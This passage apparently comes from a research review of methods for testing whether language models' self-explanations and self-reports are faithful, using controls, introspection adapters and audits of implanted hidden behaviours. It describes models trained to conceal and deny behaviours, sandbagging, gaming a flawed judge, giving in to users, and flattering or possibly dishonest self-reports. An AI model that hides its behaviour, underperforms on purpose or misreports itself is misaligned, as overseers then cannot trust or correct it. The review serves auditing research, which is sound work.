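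The researchers looked for signs of cheating and found that the models had not started copying more of the question, which was the most obvious trick. The models did write shorter explanations, especially when they left out the inserted word. Shorter explanations are less likely to mention a harmless word by accident, but they may also omit context that a reader needs.

The researchers also used supervised training to teach other copies of the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a word had changed their answer. The correlation with the truth rose to 0.537 for Llama and 0.552 for Qwen. But this training did not teach the copies to disclose the word's influence when they explained their answers. They often wrote that the word had made no difference.

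There are reasons for caution about the gains from the reward. Half the insertions in the data were influential, so the scores aren't comparable with those from naturally occurring mixtures. In the invented example, changing to this mixture is enough to raise the short explanations' score from 0.27 to 0.50. The researchers also recorded which words were influential before training began and didn't update the record as the model changed, so some of the gain may come from the model's answers drifting towards the old record.

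Finally, the ability to report insertions barely transferred from one kind to another. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.178 on hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Qwen showed no such effect, and training on hints did not help either model report random words. The models may mostly have learned to report one kind of insertion. A model trained on reproduction scores might likewise learn to describe only the behaviours it saw in training.

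### Hints and cut-off reasoning

Two older tests, both from 2023, examine the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models often chose A for the next question too, but their reasoning did not mention the pattern. Lanham and colleagues cut the written reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, it probably did not depend on the altered part.

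A hint test measures whether the text describes how the model decided, which Siegel and colleagues call *explanatory faithfulness*. A truncation test measures whether the answer depends on the text, which they call *causal faithfulness*. A model could work out a sum internally and then write down exactly how it did so. Deleting the written steps would not change the answer, so the truncation test would wrongly score a true description as unfaithful.

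Both tests become less informative as models get stronger. A stronger model can answer more questions without writing anything down, so cutting its reasoning changes fewer answers. A crude hint may also fail to change its answers, which leaves fewer changed answers to examine. A score can therefore fall because the questions are easier for the model, not because its reasoning is less faithful. To avoid this, the tests need questions that the model can't answer without written steps, and hints that demonstrably change its answers. Eftekharizadeh's experiment with an expert's supposed opinion showed that such hints still exist.

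Stronger models cause the opposite problem in a reproduction test. They follow instructions so well that they can reproduce the behaviour from almost any description that names it, so the test can no longer separate good descriptions from poor ones.

### Testing the scores themselves

A score should at least prefer a real explanation to a random one. Chun Sik Chan and colleagues, a different group from the creators of FRAME, turned this idea into a measure called *diagnosticity* in 2022:

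diagnosticity = pairs in which the real explanation scores higher ÷ all pairs

Each pair contains an explanation from an established method and a random one for the same input. An earlier study found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency did better than other scores, but Zhao and Aletras later reported averages of only 0.394 for normalised comprehensiveness and 0.349 for normalised sufficiency. Their softer versions of the two scores reached 0.529 and 0.462.

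Chance is 0.5, so only one of the four beats it, and only slightly. Ties may explain some of these low scores. The formulas replace negative differences with zero, which can give both explanations the same score, and the measure counts a tie as a failure. Anyone using diagnosticity should report ties separately.

The measure also assumes that the established methods are more faithful than random choice. If a method is poor, even a perfect score will not rate it above random choice. Zaman and Srivastava's 2025 causal version removes this assumption. They edit a fact that the model relies on, so they know which of two explanations fits the edited model, and then check whether the score rates that explanation higher.

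Testers can do the same for a reproduction test with implanted behaviours. For each of twenty behaviours, they would write a correct description and an equally fluent wrong one, and measure how much of the gap each closes. If the correct description closes more of the gap in only 12 of the 20 cases, the test is hardly better than a coin toss. Some of the wrong descriptions should give the right behaviour but the wrong cause, because those are the hardest to catch.

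### Whether repaired scores suit self-descriptions

In their 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations. Besides the tests' failed assumptions, they point out that an altered prompt may cause a refusal, and that artificial inputs may contain patterns a model can exploit. Hsia and colleagues' detector shows how much such a pattern can distort a score. Just asking for an explanation can also change the answer the model is supposed to explain.

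Most of these objections have a practical remedy. Testers can use repeated runs as a baseline for chance, and rewordings that keep the meaning as a baseline for sensitivity to phrasing. They can count refusals separately. They can also record the answer first and ask for the explanation in a new conversation, as the July training study did, though the model is then explaining an answer it has been shown.

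Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a model may answer from memory, but their objection partly supports the tests. They accept that if an explanation credits certain words and deleting those words doesn't change the answer, this can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. The main alternative is that the words did cause the original answer, and a backup cause produced the same answer once they were deleted.

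These criticisms apply most strongly to ranking self-explanations by a single score from an older benchmark. They apply less strongly to a controlled test of one claim. If the word "greyish" changes the answer in all twenty runs, other harmless adjectives do not, and the explanation never mentions the word, then the explanation has left out a cause. That conclusion doesn't require correcting for verbosity or leakage. Those corrections matter when a tester averages thousands of such cases into one score. The tester should then also publish the score's components, including how often explanations mentioned factors that made no difference.

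## Testing whether the model knows this about itself

A self-description could pass every test described so far even if the model knew nothing about itself that an outsider doesn't. Like the assistant that answers in one sentence, a model can learn its habits by reading its own replies, but a user who read the same replies could describe those habits equally well. A model that follows instructions will follow either description, so a reproduction test can't distinguish the model's description from the user's.

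A developer might ask a model what it would do in a situation that is too rare or too expensive to test, so nobody can check the answer. The answer may reveal an unusual habit if it draws on self-knowledge, but it will miss such habits if it draws only on knowledge of how AI assistants usually behave.

Aoki and colleagues describe a case in which a model seemed to know something about itself that an outside observer could also infer. A model's *sampling temperature* is a setting that controls how much chance affects its choice of words. Comşa and Shanahan had reported that a model could tell its own temperature after writing a sentence. But Song and colleagues found that the model generally reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. A different model that saw the same request and sentence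 judged the temperature just as well.

### Comparing the description with an outsider's

To find out whether a description draws on self-knowledge, a tester can collect three others for comparison:

- An outside observer's description. Another model or a person gets the same evidence as the model under test, such as the conversation so far, and describes that model's behaviour.
- Another model's description of itself. A different model answers the same question about its own behaviour.
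- A description of AI assistants in general. The model under test answers the same question with "a capable AI assistant" in place of "you".

The tester then scores all four texts the same way, for example by putting each in the model's prompt and measuring the gap closed. Suppose the model's own description closes 85% of the gap and the observer's closes 84%. The 85% is no evidence of self-knowledge, because the observer wrote a nearly as good description from the visible evidence. Mayne and colleagues used a similar control when they replaced models' explanations with ones from other models, and most of the gain in prediction remained.

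A tie shows only that the test can't tell self-knowledge from outside observation. The model may still have self-knowledge, just as you can know that you are hungry even when everyone in the room can hear your stomach. To tell the two apart, the tester needs a behaviour that the outsider can't see.

The outside observer can be very simple. In one kind of introspection experiment, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's activations. They show the model some sentences with their groups and ask it to sort new ones, which seems to require access to the activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) trained basic classifiers using only the sentences' embeddings from before the model had processed them. The classifiers did at least as well as the model. When the researchers used groups unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy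 fell almost to that of always choosing the larger group.

### Mostly a description of AI assistants

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) applied all three controls to nine evaluations of AI behaviours such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and treating people differently by age, sex or race. Six of the study's twelve model entries are small and medium-sized models. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without extra reasoning.

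Every evaluation compares a range of situations. In the evaluation of *sycophancy*, or giving in to users, the model answers multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. After each right answer, the user insists that another option is correct, and the researchers measure how often the model gives in. This rate varies by subject. The model also predicts its rate for each subject, and the score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates. A model that makes the same prediction for every subject scores 0.

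These are the averages across models and evaluations:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, given a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model about AI agents in general, same description | +0.16 |
| The model about itself, shown its record in other situations | +0.19 |
| An outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4), shown the same record | +0.28 |
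| The model about itself, shown the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model about AI agents in general, same items | +0.28 |
| Other models about themselves (average), same items | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour (average) | +0.53 |

When the models saw only a description of the situation, their answers about themselves were almost useless. Seeing the exact items helped, but it also helped them predict what AI agents do in general. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could easily be chance, so asking about "you" had no detectable advantage.

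The +0.35 overstates how well other models do, because averaging several answers cancels some of their errors. Blandfort and Pawar also compared models one to one by scoring each model's answers against every model's behaviour. Each model's answers correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour.

An outside analyst might outperform the model just by being better at reading evidence. To rule this out, the researchers had six models read one another's records as well as their own. From these records, the models predicted their own behaviour (+0.24) no better than one another's (+0.25).

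A model's poor score at predicting its own behaviour means little if that behaviour barely differs from other models'. All the models found roughly the same academic subjects hard, and only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in their accuracy was specific to one model. When the models acted as an airline agent under pressure from customers to break company policy, the share was about 97%. Yet even when they saw the opening of each case, their predictions for this evaluation correlated at only +0.11 with their behaviour. That figure is based on seven situations per model, and predicting a long conversation from its opening is hard for anyone.

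The results may reflect a little self-knowledge. When the models saw the exact items, their predictions added slightly to what could be predicted from other models' behaviour (a correlation of +0.12 after controlling for that behaviour). But a model could also achieve this by reading the items well.

### A flattering bias

Asking about "you" did have one consistent effect, which was to make the models' predictions more favourable. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the models' predictions for themselves were 15 percentage points lower than their predictions for AI agents in general. On knowledge questions, where a high rate is good, they were 7 points higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, but they had correctly predicted in advance that the self-reports would be lower than the measured rates.

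The wording may be partly responsible, because "Would you give in?" invites a statement of policy, while a question about AI agents in general invites an estimate of how often they give in. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly zero. The share fell to 49% when the researchers changed only the subject of the final question to AI agents in general.

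A model's claim that it would never do something is therefore weak reassurance. A tester who can't measure the behaviour should at least also ask the model what AI agents in general would do, since that answer will probably be as accurate and less flattering.

### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar then measured how often each of four models answered "yes" to various kinds of question, and fine-tuned each model to predict its own rates. All four became much better at predicting a measure of their own bias towards answering "yes".

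But the training also changed the behaviour, shifting the bias by about 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B and 5 points in Gemma-4-31B. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the trained Llama partly describes its behaviour from before the training, although the column labels in their table imply a closer match with its new behaviour. Either way, anyone who trains a model to describe itself has to measure its behaviour again afterwards, and further rounds of training could keep changing it.

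### Evidence that models do know something

Other experiments have found knowledge that doesn't look generic. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without training them to report it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on insecure code that could then say, "The code I write is insecure." The question doesn't suggest that answer, and an ordinary assistant would be unlikely to give it.

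The report might still have a simple cause. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that adding a single fixed list of numbers to a model's activations could recover the full effect. If fine-tuning pushes every answer towards the idea of insecurity, that includes answers about the model's own code. One could check this by asking the same model about code written by AI assistants in general. If it calls that code insecure too, its statement about itself is true but not specific to itself.

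Singh and colleagues describe stronger evidence from an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), who trained models to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different features. The models then reported those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, an outsider who hadn't seen the decisions couldn't have guessed them, and a model couldn't have inferred them from how AI assistants usually behave.

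Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, compared models trained to explain themselves with other models trained in the same way to explain them. In one task, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". The explainer had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and what the new answer would be. A copy of Qwen trained for this task was right 83.4% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B, trained in the same way to explain Qwen, was right 58.1% of the time. Without the training, Qwen was right only 8.9% of the time.

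In another task, the explainers described what individual directions in Llama-3.1-8B's activations represent. Llama again did better than Qwen. It also beat a Llama model almost nine times its size. The gap was clearest on whole activations, which it had not seen in training, where it scored 49.7 out of 100 against the larger model's 33.8. But Llama-3-8B, the previous version, scored 49.3. Li and colleagues also found that explainers did better the more their activations resembled those of the model they were explaining.

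Similarity may explain much of a model's advantage over outside observers in predicting its own behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes earlier work which found that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, with no extra benefit from being the same model. A tester should therefore include a closely related model among the outside observers. If it predicts the model's behaviour as well as the model itself does, the advantage comes from the two working in similar ways. That is a real advantage over a dissimilar model, but it doesn't require the model to recognise anything as its own.

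### Why the results differ

The experiments test different kinds of knowledge. Li and colleagues ask what will happen with one particular question, which a model can find out by working through the question. Blandfort and Pawar ask how a behaviour varies across many situations. They suggest that no single run of the model contains this information, because a tendency shows only over many runs. One of their experiments fits this hypothesis. Training Llama-3.3-70B to predict features of its next answer, such as the second word, raised its accuracy from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its general self-reports and its behaviour barely changed (+0.18 to +0.19).

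Correlation is also a demanding measure. A model could correctly estimate that it gives in to users about 30% of the time, but fail to report that it does so more often on law than on physics. It would give the same figure for every subject and score zero. Betley and colleagues' models needed to report only that they had a certain behaviour, and recent training had made that behaviour prominent.

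A model may also know how it would behave but be unwilling to say so. Most models in Blandfort and Pawar's study denied that they would ever misuse a tool, even when shown a full description of the pressure they would face. The researchers can't entirely rule out that these models were misreporting rather than ignorant, though they tried several ways of making an admission easier and found no hidden knowledge in most models.

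The neologisms from the start of this report are closer to Betley and colleagues' case. Gemma had one new behaviour per word, and its prompt contained no examples of that behaviour. Apart from lucky guesses and anything Gemini added when it condensed the answers, any true information in Gemma's descriptions must have come from the trained embedding. That doesn't mean Gemma could describe behaviours it learned in its original training.

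*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. A positive result on one task therefore shouldn't count as evidence of privileged access on another.

### Checking reports against implanted behaviours

Researchers can check a model's self-reports directly if they trained the behaviour into the model themselves. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave hundreds of copies of Llama-3.3-70B known behaviours, such as downplaying fire risks or mentioning tidal pools in any context. They then trained a single *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters, that makes each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. They hope the adapter will also work on models with behaviours it has never seen.

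The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess them. An AI investigator with access to the adapter found the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The investigator could make ten guesses per model, and one correct guess counted as success.

The adapter was better at revealing behaviours than their causes. One model had learned dozens of habits for getting high scores from a flawed automatic judge. With the adapter, its self-reports included 16 of 52 habits, compared with 2 without it, but they never mentioned the pursuit of high scores. The adapter also produced many false reports. When the researchers attached it to the original Llama, the model's self-reports often included behaviours from the adapter's training examples. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that their method produces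 introspection in the strict sense.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the same method on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. They asked each model 100 general questions about itself, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if at least one of the five replies described the target behaviour. The adapter's hit rate was 100% for a model that inserts French phrases into English answers, but 0% for one that switches to French entirely. For that second model and one other, at least 99% of the replies confidently described a behaviour the model didn't have, which would have misled an auditor who trusted them.

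Their own method, SAR, trains a separate adapter for each model. They subtract the model's average activations on ordinary prompts from its average activations on its fine-tuning prompts, and treat the difference as the direction that represents the hidden behaviour. They then train the adapter to keep the model's activations close to this direction while the model answers questions about itself. Another part of the training keeps the model describing the behaviour in plain English, since otherwise it might start answering in French instead.

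SAR had an average hit rate of 66%, compared with 39% for the older adapter, and had some success with every model. Confident false reports fell from 59% to 29% of all replies, though the reduction appears smaller when based on independent raters' labels. The hit rate can be high even when most replies are wrong. If each reply had an independent 20% chance of being right, at least one of five would be right about 67% of the time. Even correct reports often included a made-up trigger for the behaviour, such as a user's greeting in Spanish.

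### Does the report reflect the model or its training data?

SAR uses the data that gave the model its hidden behaviour, so its reports might only repeat that data. Kutsyk and Zieliński looked for reports that went beyond it. One model had learned to give false answers to trivia questions, such as naming Paris as the capital of Latvia, and had then begun to give false answers to other questions too. A narrow report, such as "I say the capital of France is Sydney", would only echo the trivia examples, while a broad one, such as "I tend to say things that are not true", covers the wider behaviour.

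An automatic judge labelled 420 of SAR's 500 replies for this model as correct and broad, and none of the older adapter's. But across the models in this test, independent raters agreed with only about 30% of the judge's "broad" labels. A broad report could also come from the data, since anyone who read a long list of wrong answers might guess that the model had learned to say false things. A better test would give the data to another model, ask what a model trained on it would do, and compare the two descriptions.

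One model had learned only to answer numbers with the names of former German cities, but then began to bring up German nationalism. This behaviour is harder to guess because the training data contains no nationalist text. Only 13 of SAR's 500 replies gave a correct broad report, compared with 37 for the older adapter.

Kutsyk and Zieliński's other test is more convincing. They saved the model that switches to French at five points during its fine-tuning and trained a SAR adapter for each version on the same data. If the reports merely echoed that data, the hit rate should have been the same for all five versions. But it was at most 8% for versions that had learned little or none of the behaviour, and above 50% for those that had mostly learned it. The reports therefore depend on the state of the model, at least for this one behaviour.

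That still isn't the same as the model knowing about its behaviour. The researchers locate the relevant direction and hold it fixed, and the model describes it. When they used a random direction instead, the reports disappeared. In this respect, SAR is closer to a natural language autoencoder than to ordinarily asking a model what it does.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways its developer did not intend. For example, training a customer-service model on ordinary conversations might weaken its refusals of harmful requests. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published. They measured how each model's answers to harmful requests had changed in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks. They then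 trained adapters to make a model report whether it had become safer, riskier or neither.

The table shows how often the reports were right for models that played no part in the training:

| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common label | 64.6% | 48.4% | 53.7% | 51.0% |
| Asking the model without an adapter | 12.9% | 22.3% | 29.4% | 31.8% |
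| Probe reading the model's activations | 66.4% | 45.0% | 50.9% | 47.1% |
| Standard introspection adapter | 71.6% | 47.0% | 52.7% | 43.6% |
| Yoshida and colleagues' adapter | 72.6% | 56.3% | 60.6% | 51.9% |

Without an adapter, the models did worse than a baseline that always gives the same answer. The standard adapter helped a lot, but in new categories it still did worse than the baseline. Its reports contained some information, since it beat the baseline on a measure that gives equal weight to safer, riskier and unchanged models. Yoshida and colleagues' adapter, which processes the changes from fine-tuning separately, was more accurate, but for Gemma in new categories it beat the baseline by less than one percentage point.

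The probe reads the model's activations from outside, and it often did about as well as the adapters, so there is little reason to prefer the model's own report for a simple verdict of safer or riskier. But an adapter can also describe the change in words, which a probe can't, and the models' descriptions were much better with either adapter than without one.

Success on implanted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours like these. One reason is that an implanted behaviour is a recent change to a known starting model, and an adapter can learn to detect such changes. A habit from the model's original training has no such starting point. Shenoy and colleagues tested this by training adapters on models that already had a hidden behaviour. The models reported it only 8–10% of the time, compared with 22–26% when the same behaviour was introduced after the adapter was trained.

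The way researchers implant a behaviour can affect the results. When Kutsyk and Zieliński changed the fine-tuning settings for the model that inserts French phrases, the older adapter's hit rate fell from 100% to 10%. Their models also learned their behaviours from example answers, whereas a model may pick up bad habits from training with rewards. Implanted behaviours are also usually distinct and easy to name. A real model may have many mild, overlapping tendencies, and no one has a list of them to check its report against.

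Before relying on such reports, a tester should therefore try the method on models with mild behaviours, several behaviours at once, behaviours that predate the adapter, and no hidden behaviour. The last group gives the rate of false alarms, which determines how far a report can be trusted. With Shenoy and colleagues' adapter, some form of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, was reported in 33.0% of replies from two models that did sandbag and 15.8% of replies from comparable models that didn't. If one model in ten sandbags, a single such reply raises the probability that a model is sandbagging from 10% to about 19%. The model still probably isn't sandbagging, but the reply may justify measuring its performance more carefully.
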